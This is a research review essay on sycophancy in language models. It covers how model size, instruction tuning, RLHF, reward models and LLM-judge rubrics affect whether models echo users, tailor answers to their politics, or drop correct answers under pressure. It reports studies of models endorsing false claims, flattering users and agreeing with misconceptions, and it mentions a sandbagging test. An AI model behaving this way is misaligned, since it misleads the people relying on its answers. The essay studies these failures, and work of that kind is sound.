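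However, large margins don't imply good judgment. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the released models gave their preferred answer a median probability of at least 0.89 but were right only 57% to 71% of the time. A firm model resists good corrections to its wrong answers just as much as bad corrections to its right ones.

The protection also largely failed in conversation. When the user said "I think the answer is X" after the model had answered, post-trained models switched to X on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the sentence came before the question. Most of them gave up the answers they were most confident in nearly as readily as those they were least confident in. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception. Yao and colleagues call the other models' behavior compliance, because a model weighing evidence would concede less when it had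 been more confident. Most of the models they tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

Larger models may resist sustained pressure better. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) applied such pressure to 17 models and measured how soon each gave way and how often it changed its stance. Scale and training for reasoning both strengthened resistance, whereas alignment tuning made models more sycophantic. Either larger margins or smaller pushes could explain the improvement with scale.

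Older evidence points the other way. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that larger versions of Google's PaLM, up to 540 billion parameters, agreed more with users on political and other questions that have no correct answer. The two results are compatible if greater capability makes models firmer mainly on questions that have a correct answer. A model might have a margin of only 0.3 on the minimum wage, so a push of 0.5 from the mention of Ben's club would reverse its answer. The same push wouldn't change its answer about the boiling point of water, where the margin might be 8. A model may therefore tailor its answers to contested questions even if the user's identity never changes its answers on a factual quiz.

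Another of Wei and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with this view, because knowing the answer wasn't enough for their models to resist the user's pressure. The models endorsed false sums when the user did, although they could tell the sums were wrong when no user gave an opinion.

### How reward can sharpen a learned habit

Those who expect feedback training to produce tailoring have a good reply to the text-prediction claim. Reward doesn't have to create a behavior. It can select one that the model already shows and make it more common. Shapira and colleagues describe the ideal outcome of RLHF with a formula:

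new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the starting model. If every answer that agrees with the user gets d more reward than every answer that doesn't, training raises the log-odds of agreement by βd. Reward then shifts the model's answers much as a push does, but permanently.

If βd = 1, a model that agrees with the user 70% of the time, because like-minded people do so in its training text, will now agree 86% of the time. A model that endorses some false claim only 2% of the time will endorse it 5% of the time. Shapira and colleagues likewise conclude from their more general result that amplification almost disappears where the starting model is already confident. A large margin therefore offers some protection against both biased raters and insistent users. But enough optimization can overcome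 it. With βd = 5, the model that endorsed the false claim 2% of the time will endorse it 75% of the time.

Selection can make answers more sycophantic even without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several drafts, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If 30% of drafts agree with the user and the reward model always scores agreeing drafts higher, picking from four drafts gives the user an agreeing answer 76% of the time.

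Tailoring in a base model therefore wouldn't refute the approval view. It would show that the model first learned to tailor its answers from text, but not how much reward added. A rise in tailoring after feedback training also wouldn't show that the model pursues approval, because reweighting its existing answers could by itself cause the rise.

### Where the predictions differ

On this view, flip rates on factual questions should fall as models grow, because margins grow, whatever happens to the push. The identity effect on contested questions could also increase, since a better text predictor would recognize Ben's politics from fainter hints. The test proposed for the approval view, in which models of different sizes get only subtle cues, therefore can't distinguish the two views if researchers run it only on finished assistants. A ceiling on agreement would be more useful evidence, because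 prediction alone should not raise agreement above the rate at which like-minded people agree with each other in the training text, which was 70% in the example above. Researchers would have to compare probabilities or many sampled answers to see this, because a model that always gives its most likely answer would agree every time.

If this view is right, base models should already tailor their answers to the user, and later training should change how much they do it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) report that three open base models sided with a user's stated opinion about 72% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for the finished versions. In two of the three model families, most of the rise came before preference training. The users in that test stated their beliefs, so the figures mainly concern echoing.

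The model's answers should depend on cues that accompany opinions in ordinary text, such as a person's political party, profession or way of writing, and not on a detail like a taste for red. They should also depend on the setting. If the prompt presents Ben's message as a post on a debate forum, a text predictor should often argue with him. A model trained to please Ben would still agree with him there, if Ben likes agreement and is the one giving the rating.

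Evaluators are the hardest case. Suppose again that the prompt names a panel of conservative economists as graders and the answer shifts toward their views. The approval view predicts this shift, but a good text predictor could also produce it by imitating the many essays and grant applications in its training text that were written for known judges. Better evidence for the approval view would be an answer tailored to a grader that the prompt never mentions and whose habits the model could have learned only during training.

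Marks and colleagues contrast two views of the model behind the Assistant. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so an Assistant with a candid character should answer the same way whoever is grading. In the other, the model is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, so the character's candor would be a poor guide to what happens when a grader is watching. In its summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is unsure whether post-training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether longer and more intensive post-training will make them less like personas. The text-prediction view is therefore least secure for the most heavily trained models, which are the ones that concern Cotra.

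## Whether tailoring grows with model size

The best-known evidence that larger models are more sycophantic comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an invented user's short first-person biography, followed by a multiple-choice question from a survey on natural language processing, a philosophy survey or a political typology quiz. These questions have no agreed answers, so a model that ignored the biography would match the user's view about as often as a random guess.

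Larger models matched the user's view more often, and the largest had a very strong preference for the user's answer. Models agreed with the user about as often without RLHF as after various numbers of RLHF training steps. Later papers often cite this work as evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy, but the result doesn't support a claim that strong. Wei and colleagues describe it that way in one passage, but in another they write more carefully that RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

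Some biographies state the user's view, which the model can echo, while others only imply it, for example by describing the user as liberal or conservative. Other researchers have described the test in both ways. A survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), describes larger models as more likely to repeat political views that the prompt expresses, which is echoing. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that adopts liberal views once a user reveals that they are liberal, which is tailoring. A combined agreement rate can't show whether echoing or tailoring grew with model size.

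### Base models that disagree

The result for models with no RLHF surprised some readers, because a model trained only to predict text has no obvious reason to predict that an assistant would agree so strongly with the user. In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger ran the natural language processing questions on OpenAI's models and found that the base models agreed with users barely more often than chance, and that larger ones agreed no more than smaller ones. Two of them, davinci and davinci-002, gave the user's answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An OpenAI employee then ran the test on the base version of GPT-4, which was not publicly available, and reported 56.7% on 1,000 questions.

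Some of OpenAI's fine-tuned models did agree strongly, notably text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The earlier text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002, although OpenAI listed the same fine-tuning method for both.

Readers proposed several explanations for the conflict. One was that the blogger's prompt left out a phrase, such as "I believe the best answer is", that Perez and colleagues had used to start the assistant's reply. Adding it changed the results little, moving davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%.

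Perez pointed out that the two analyses also used different statistics. His team had counted the questions on which the user's answer was the more probable one, whereas the blogger had averaged the probabilities. A model that gives the user's answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 55% on the average and 100% on the count. The blogger recalculated the results with the count and got nearly the same numbers, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain why OpenAI's models scored so low. It does affect how to read the Anthropic result, because a high count can come from a slight but consistent lean toward the user, which text prediction alone could produce.

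The longest argument was about whether Anthropic's model with zero steps of RLHF was a true base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model already fine-tuned to behave as though its prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. If Perez and colleagues had used that model, it might have picked up its tendency to agree from the assistant character. Perez replied that they had not used this fine-tuning. Differences in training data are therefore the most plausible explanation, though outsiders can't test it on these models.

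Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open model lineages through 741 saved checkpoints. They wrote a moral verdict into the assistant's side of a conversation, had the user state the opposite opinion, and measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict than it did after a neutral remark. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded to the user at the first checkpoint they measured. For OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps when its developers added instruction-style data, before any post-training. For Apertus v1 8B, it was only 10 points at the end of pretraining and rose to 27 with supervised fine-tuning.

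These models differ in size by at most about a factor of two, but their base versions differ widely in sycophancy. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore both have measured their base models correctly, and a size trend in one developer's base models may not hold for another's. The users in Huang and Cai's study stated their opinions, so the result is about models echoing those opinions and giving in to pressure, not inferring who the user is.

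### Better at pleasing, or better at reading the question

Wei and colleagues found the same trend with size in Google's PaLM, using the same three question sets and 1,000 examples from each. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8 points from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0 points at 540 billion. It also rose with size in Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version. When the researchers removed the user's views from the prompts, the models did not favor the answers that would have matched them, so the agreement came from the biographies.

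Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for larger models to be more sycophantic. In a footnote, they suggested that larger models might simply be better at identifying which option corresponds to the user's opinion. A small calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose a model identifies the user's preferred option on a share r of two-option questions and chooses it 90% of the time when it does. On the rest, it guesses. Its agreement rate is then:

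0.9r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 + 0.4r

If r is 20% for a hypothetical small model, 70% for a medium one and 95% for a large one, agreement rises from 58% to 78% to 88%. These gains of 20 and then 10 points are almost the same as PaLM's, but the three hypothetical models have the same tendency to please the user and differ only in how well they match a biography to an option.

That improvement counts as tailoring only where the model has to infer the user's view from the biography. Researchers could separate the ability to infer that view from the inclination to agree with it by first asking each model which option the user would choose, then comparing agreement only on the questions where the model identified that option correctly. Wei and colleagues didn't do this, so their explanation remains a guess.

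Training could also affect these models more than size did. Instruction tuning raised PaLM-8B's agreement by 26.0 points, more than the increase from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters did. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the Flan-PaLM models for 1,000 steps on examples in which a claim's truth didn't depend on the user's opinion. Agreement on the opinion questions fell by between 4.7 and 10.0 points. The largest drop was as big as the rise from the nearly ninefold increase to 540 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Bard weren't very sycophantic on these questions.

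### Factual answers hold better in larger models

The pattern is different for factual questions. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a true answer and a plausible false one. They kept only questions on which the model preferred the true answer without pressure and could produce it unaided in at least one of 20 attempts. They then added 13 pieces of social context, one at a time.

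Eight of these endorsed the false answer. An argument from an expert flipped 55% of answers, a random person's testimonial 46%, a bribe for the wrong answer 33%, and a majority opinion 21%. When the user claimed to believe the false answer, the flip rate rose from 17% for a very unsure user to 47% for a very sure one. The other five endorsed no answer. Four only described the user as a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor, and the fifth offered a reward without saying what for. Each of these five flipped fewer than 1% of answers.

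De Marez and colleagues compared sizes using each model's flip rate under whichever pressure flipped it most often. Size mattered more than model family or instruction tuning alone, but the effect of size depended on instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned model was more robust than the base model of the same size in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B.

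They then measured margin and push separately. The table compares the smallest and largest models within each family, in log-odds. The figures are medians, so the first two rows don't add up exactly to the third.

| From the smallest to the largest model | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Growth in resistance to the push | −0.85 | +1.44 |
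| Growth in the margin left after the push | +2.19 | +9.55 |
| Share of comparisons in which the larger model ended with the higher margin | 81.0% | 94.1% |

Larger models favored the true answer more strongly, whether base or instruction-tuned. Pressure moved larger base models further toward the false answer than smaller ones, but it moved larger instruction-tuned models less far. The change among base models is small and mixed, with larger models resisting pressure more on some questions and less on others. It may also be partly due to measuring the effect in log-odds.

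Flip rates alone would have hidden much of this. They fell clearly with size among instruction-tuned models but showed no clear trend among base models, even though the larger base model usually ended up preferring the truth more strongly. The larger base model kept 716 answers that the smaller one gave up, but gave up 129 that the smaller one kept.

This is the most careful evidence on size, but it covers only two-option questions in a fixed format, and the largest model tested is small by 2026 standards. As described earlier, a large margin protected answers much less in conversation. Still, the evidence on size agrees with what Hong and colleagues found about size and sustained pressure.

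The identity-only result is good evidence that mentioning a person doesn't by itself disrupt factual answers, but it is weak evidence about tailoring. Describing the user as a professor doesn't favor either of two answers, so sycophancy would not lead a model to choose the false one. None of the descriptions mentioned politics, and none of the questions asked for an opinion. The model also preferred the true answer at the start, so its preference could have shifted considerably without changing its answer. The figure pools all 56 models, so it can't show whether larger ones respond more.

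### Why opinions and facts can scale differently

Greater capability may make models firmer mainly on questions that have a correct answer. If Anna suggests that the federal minimum wage began in 1948, a small model might agree, while a large one will probably stick with 1938. A larger model also knows more arguments about whether her state should raise its minimum wage, but they support both sides, so its preference won't necessarily be stronger.

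A larger model is also better at recognizing what Anna would like to hear, and on the opinion question there may be little to outweigh this. As a model becomes more capable, it can therefore become both harder to mislead about facts and more likely to agree with the user about politics.

However, a model that can correctly reject a false statement may still agree with it when the user does, as Wei and colleagues showed with the false sums described earlier. In their published example, the user claimed both to be a mathematics professor and to agree with the sum, combining a claim to expertise with a stated belief. The expert's argument was also the most effective pressure on the 56 newer models.

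In some cases, a weak model resists a suggestion only because it can't follow it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 on 100 hard arithmetic word problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 followed the hint on 8 problems and GPT-3.5 on none, though GPT-5.1 solved more of them correctly (76% against 43%). On an easier set, GPT-3.5 followed the hint 24% to 32% of the time. The proposed explanation is that only a fairly capable model can construct a plausible route from its own working to a wrong answer. The comparison covers only 100 problems and two models that differ in much more than size, but it is a reason not to treat a small model's low score as evidence of independence.

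Tailoring is also harder to measure on political questions because models already lean one way. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared popular models' answers with German parties' positions using the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool that matches voters with parties. The models favored left-leaning parties, and larger models did so most. If a large model already supports a raise before it knows who is asking, its answer can't move much further left for Anna but can move far to the right for Ben. Testing only progressive users could therefore make tailoring seem to shrink with size, while testing only conservative users could make it seem to grow. Comparing the two users' answers with each other and with the neutral answer at each model size would avoid this mistake.

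### What successive releases can show

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight models from three generations of Google's Gemini with 350 prompts designed to elicit agreement or praise. A Gemini model scored the responses from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). Without protective instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

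Comparing the larger Pro and smaller Flash models within a generation is closer to a test of size, if tier is a reasonable proxy for it. Averaged over prompts with and without protective instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than Flash (1.94 against 1.71), but Gemini 3.0 Pro was slightly less so (1.46 against 1.53). When users asked for praise, a model from the highest tier tested had the worst score in every generation. In 3.0, the two Pro versions scored 3.19 and 3.29, while Flash scored 2.64. This hints that larger models flatter more readily when asked, but the result concerns praise in general and doesn't compare responses to different users.

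The scoring limits what these differences can show. Keough checked the automated judge against five human raters on 73 responses, chosen because the judge had scored them inconsistently. Within each generation, the correlation between the judge's and humans' scores was only 0.08 to 0.37. DeepSeek V3, a model from another developer, gave scores 0.34 points lower on average, which is more than the gap between Pro and Flash in either generation. Keough also cites Wei and colleagues as showing that larger models are more sycophantic because they detect user intent better, but Wei and colleagues only suggested something like this in a footnote.

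A short system instruction to put truth ahead of agreement reduced the average from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than any between model generations. If a developer adds a similar instruction, or trains the same behavior into the next release, that change could easily hide any effect of model size.

Other developers report improvement. The tracking site Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* gives sycophancy scores of 14.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. According to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic claims in the model's system card (the safety report published with a release) that it is less sycophantic than earlier Claude models and other frontier models. Anthropic also describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet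 4.6, but says Sonnet 5 is less well aligned overall than recent models from its more capable Opus and Mythos classes.

These reports make it hard to argue that more capable models must be more sycophantic. They don't show that size reduced sycophancy, because new releases also differ in training data, post-training and sometimes the tests used. Developers who find sycophancy in one model also have good reason to train against it in the next.

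Alibaba's open Qwen models show that resistance to sycophancy can differ widely between models of the same size. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured five of them with an index on which higher values mean stronger resistance. Resistance rose with size in both generations that had two models, from 2.59 at 2 billion parameters to 6.42 at 4 billion in Qwen3.5, and from 13.72 at 7 billion to 19.34 at 14 billion in Qwen2.5. But the 4-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen3 generation scored 13.09, about twice as high as its Qwen3.5 counterpart. Comparing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-2B would therefore overstate the effect of size, since most of the difference between their scores came from something else.

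*SyPS* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to social cues in a prompt, also found uneven results across developers. Its exploratory analysis of size found no steady trend. The largest model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive on average, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Tests like these also average over users, so a release with a better score could still give Anna and Ben opposite advice on the minimum wage.

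### Size and identity have rarely varied together

None of these studies compares models of different sizes from the same family while changing only the user's political or group identity. The closest is the sandbagging test mentioned earlier, in which Perez and colleagues tested models of several sizes and varied how educated the user seemed.

Studies that isolate the effect of the user's identity mostly compare different products. No two of the thirteen models that Fu and colleagues tested differ only in size. The same is true of the six frontier models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which kept the policy questions fixed and changed only who was asking. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models survey questions with user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education.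 Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The team chose its models to cover different developers and regions, so the range of gaps can't be attributed to size. Haiku may tailor less because of its training, and it also declined to answer 17.9% of the biography prompts on the first attempt.

Two other studies do find that relevant abilities grow with size. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) tests how well models handle personalized answers. Qwen models improved steadily from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, gaining 11 points on one of the medium-difficulty tasks. Models trained for reasoning did no better than ordinary chat models, so better reasoning alone doesn't explain the skill. The skill is useful as well as risky, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether models tailor their answers to questions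 that should have the same answer for everyone.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the political case. It gave seven open models some 200,000 invented personas and had them answer a political questionnaire. Larger models showed wider and more polarized shifts. But the models were playing the personas, not answering users who fit them. A model that can answer convincingly as a conservative knows enough to guess Ben's opinions, but it might still give Ben the same advice it gives Anna.

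So no one has yet run the test proposed earlier, which uses faint cues and models that differ only in size. Researchers could run it with the four conditions on one family of open models, and separately ask each model to guess what Ben believes. If the answers to Anna and Ben differed more in larger models, even on questions where small and large models guessed equally well, size would be increasing how much models use information about users, and not only how well they infer it.

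## Whether feedback training adds tailoring or amplifies what pretraining taught

Feedback training is easier to study in parts than model size, because researchers can examine raters' comparisons, the reward and the trained model separately. If the approval view is right, raters' preference for agreement should pass from the comparisons to the reward and then to the model's behavior. Perez and colleagues found that agreement changed little during RLHF, but they examined only the behavior.

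### What raters prefer

Sharma and colleagues examined crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive. A regression then predicted people's choices from those features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A shows more of the feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they show it equally. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the weighted total into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

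Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred, though not always the best. The effect was small, as no single feature changed the chance that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues had one feature for beliefs the user states and another for beliefs the user only implies, but their regression couldn't reliably separate the two effects, so they reported a combined figure. This limits what the result shows about tailoring, because raters may have rewarded echoes of stated opinions, correct guesses about unstated ones, or both.

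The regression also doesn't distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that distinction using the grader described earlier, which labels the validity of each claim. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

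| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result everywhere. In Community Alignment, annotators chose the single most agreeable of the four responses only 5.3% of the time.

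The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and models learn to flatter them.

That is a fair description of the averages, but there are exceptions. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, such as a user's wrong belief that they behaved well in a quarrel, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, larger than any gap reported there for valid claims. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly favored the less agreeable response. Raising the stakes of the claim increased the gap from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but reduced it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

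This may depend partly on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback rewards agreement most when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they then favor answers that share their misconceptions. Chatbot Arena collects ratings this way, and its large gap for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. The earlier calculation, in which feedback from strangers trained a model not to tailor its answers, also fits. But the collections also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters, so comparing them can't establish whether the conjecture is right.

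Training a model on choices that favor justified agreement could still teach it to agree with invalid claims. If most claims in the dataset are valid, the model might learn that agreement itself earns reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they audited the choices without training a model on them.

### From ratings to reward

Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model scored a convincing endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

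The 95% figure exaggerates the problem because it compares persuasive, detailed endorsements with corrections that give no explanation. Sharma and colleagues also used another preference model to choose each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer.

Crowdworkers similarly tended to prefer the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. They probably made mistakes more because they had trouble telling which answer was true than because they enjoyed hearing their own views. A reward can therefore favor sycophantic answers even if raters don't want to be flattered.

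Using the preference model to select responses or train a model had mixed effects. When it picked the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model, the chosen responses followed users' wrong answers less often and repeated their mistakes less often, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often, and its comments on users' work depended more on whether the user liked it. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a preference model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning, but it remained.

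They also made another version of the same preference model by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversations it scored. This version consistently picked less sycophantic responses. The preference model could evidently recognize truthful answers but didn't give them enough weight by default.

### When another model is the judge

Many developers now take part of their training reward from a language model that grades answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria can accidentally reward sycophancy. They screened 3,602 values that AI systems have expressed in real conversations and chose 20 that were likely to make the grading model favor agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus turned each value into two grading rubrics, one that rewarded the value and one that rewarded its opposite.

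The instructions to Claude Opus didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics came close to requiring it. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct separately under each rubric. In each step, the model wrote several responses to a prompt, the judge scored them, and training made responses that scored above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained toward the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to show the value had the higher rate. The gap had been 0.34 points at step 10 and 1.66 at step 500, so it was still growing.

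The experiment shows that optimization can pick up an incentive hidden in a rubric, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens. The team chose values that were likely to produce the effect, while 20 values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Training with a neutral rubric produced 37.9% agreement, so emphasizing the selected values added only 2 points beyond ordinary training. The study used one small model. It also measured agreement with claims in users' messages, so it can't show whether the rubrics made the model more responsive to who the user was.

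### When optimization amplifies a behavior

The theorem in Shapira and colleagues' paper, mentioned earlier, gives the exact condition under which optimization makes a behavior more common. Let g be 1 for an answer that shows the behavior and 0 for one that doesn't, let r be the reward, and let β be the strength of optimization. For any one prompt:

change in the rate of the behavior = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

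The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over those answers. Since Z is always positive, the behavior becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. If the starting model shows the behavior at rate p, the formula becomes:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers that show the behavior, and m₀ is the average among the rest. When optimization is weak, the sign depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When optimization is strong, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few of them can outweigh many low-scoring ones.

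Suppose Anna wrongly says that the federal minimum wage began in 1948, and the starting model agrees with her 20% of the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Four fifths of the agreeing answers are clumsy and earn 0, while the remaining fifth are fluent and warm and earn 3. Agreeing answers therefore earn 0.6 on average, less than corrections.

| Strength of optimization (β) | m₁ (agreeing answers) | m₀ (corrections) | Rate of agreement after training |
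|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 19% |
| 1 | 4.82 | 2.72 | 31% |
| 2 | 81.5 | 7.39 | 73% |

With the same reward, the model becomes slightly more honest after light training but agrees with Anna most of the time after heavy training. A developer who checked only the average reward, or only an early checkpoint, would have expected heavy training to make the model more honest. A similar effect could explain why sycophancy about users' mistakes fell when Claude 2's preference model was used to pick from 32 responses but rose during reinforcement learning, although the two procedures also differed in other ways.

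Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy from the same formula. Subtracting (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief returns agreement to its starting rate while changing the trained model as little as possible. With β = 1, the penalty in Anna's case would be 0.57. They haven't tested this version in training, and it depends on a detector that reliably recognizes endorsement, including endorsement by selective framing.

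To test whether reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction, researchers took factual questions that included a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several ordinary responses made agreement more common as the number of responses grew, while on the others it made agreement rarer.

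This is good evidence for the mechanism, but not for the size of its effect in a deployed assistant. The theorem assumes a reward learned from unlimited data and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum. The tests also gave the model an explicit suggestion or objection from the user. Applying the theorem to tailoring would require setting g to 1 when Ben gets the conservative answer to a question on which he has given no opinion. Feedback training would increase this behavior only if conservative answers received higher rewards than progressive ones when Ben asked, and Shapira and colleagues didn't measure that difference.

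### What base models already do

Yao and colleagues studied the models themselves, using the 13 versions mentioned earlier. OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 publish their intermediate stages, so the team had versions from after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization and at release. Tülu 3 starts from the base version of Llama-3.1. For Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the team had only the base and released versions.

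One study varied who endorsed an answer before the model gave its own. The speaker could be the user, a professor of the subject, a stranger, or a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The study measured how far each endorsement pushed each model toward the suggested option. It then made ten comparisons, such as whether the professor moved the model more than the unreliable stranger did, and whether an insistent user moved it more than a hesitant one. Across four datasets and five pairs of base and released models, the direction of the difference was the same before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases.

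So base models already give different weight to different speakers, and post-training rarely reverses the order. But the ten comparisons involve fairly clear contrasts, and Yao and colleagues report that post-training rearranges the speakers in the middle of the ranking. Much of the push toward an option also has nothing to do with who is speaking. A sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement.

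Post-training changed the size of the differences between sentences more than it changed their ranking. In the base models, the most and least effective sentences were only 1 or 2 units of log-odds apart. In the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, that gap was several times as large, and a claim by the professor or the user had an effect 2 to 4 units larger than a bare mention. In the Llama-3.1 family, including Tülu 3, the gap stayed about the same as in the base model. The view that post-training amplifies what pretraining taught therefore fits deference to a claim in the prompt well in every family except Llama, where it fits poorly.

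### Giving way in conversation

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues used an objection that gave no reason and named no alternative: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They again sorted correct answers into fifths by margin. The base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 gave up at most 20% of the answers in each fifth, except in Qwen2.5's two least certain fifths. Yao and colleagues left out OLMo-2's base version because it stopped giving usable answers after the objection.

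The released models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers, and Llama-3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. Even among the most certain fifth of answers, the models abandoned between 6% and 52%. At each level of certainty, every post-trained version abandoned its answers more often than its base version did. Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training installs this behavior, because the base models showed too little of it to call the change amplification.

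Preference training didn't consistently increase sycophancy. Tülu 3 gave in to users most often after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and preference optimization then lowered the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every stage.

This helps reconcile older studies, which found sycophancy in base models by placing opinions in the prompt, with Hong and colleagues' finding that alignment tuning makes models less resistant to repeated pressure. But neither of Yao and colleagues' tests measures tailoring. Someone always states an answer in the endorsement test, and the objection test reveals nothing about the user except that they disagree.

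### Whether instruction tuning makes models follow cues

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute more to post-training in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested the base and released versions of five models with seven kinds of misleading cue. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer. The others include irrelevant facts or arguments, flawed worked examples, and a false record of the model's earlier answer. The table shows the number of prompts on which a cue made the model switch from the correct answer to the wrong one the cue pointed to.

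| Model | Flips in the base version | Flips in the released version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

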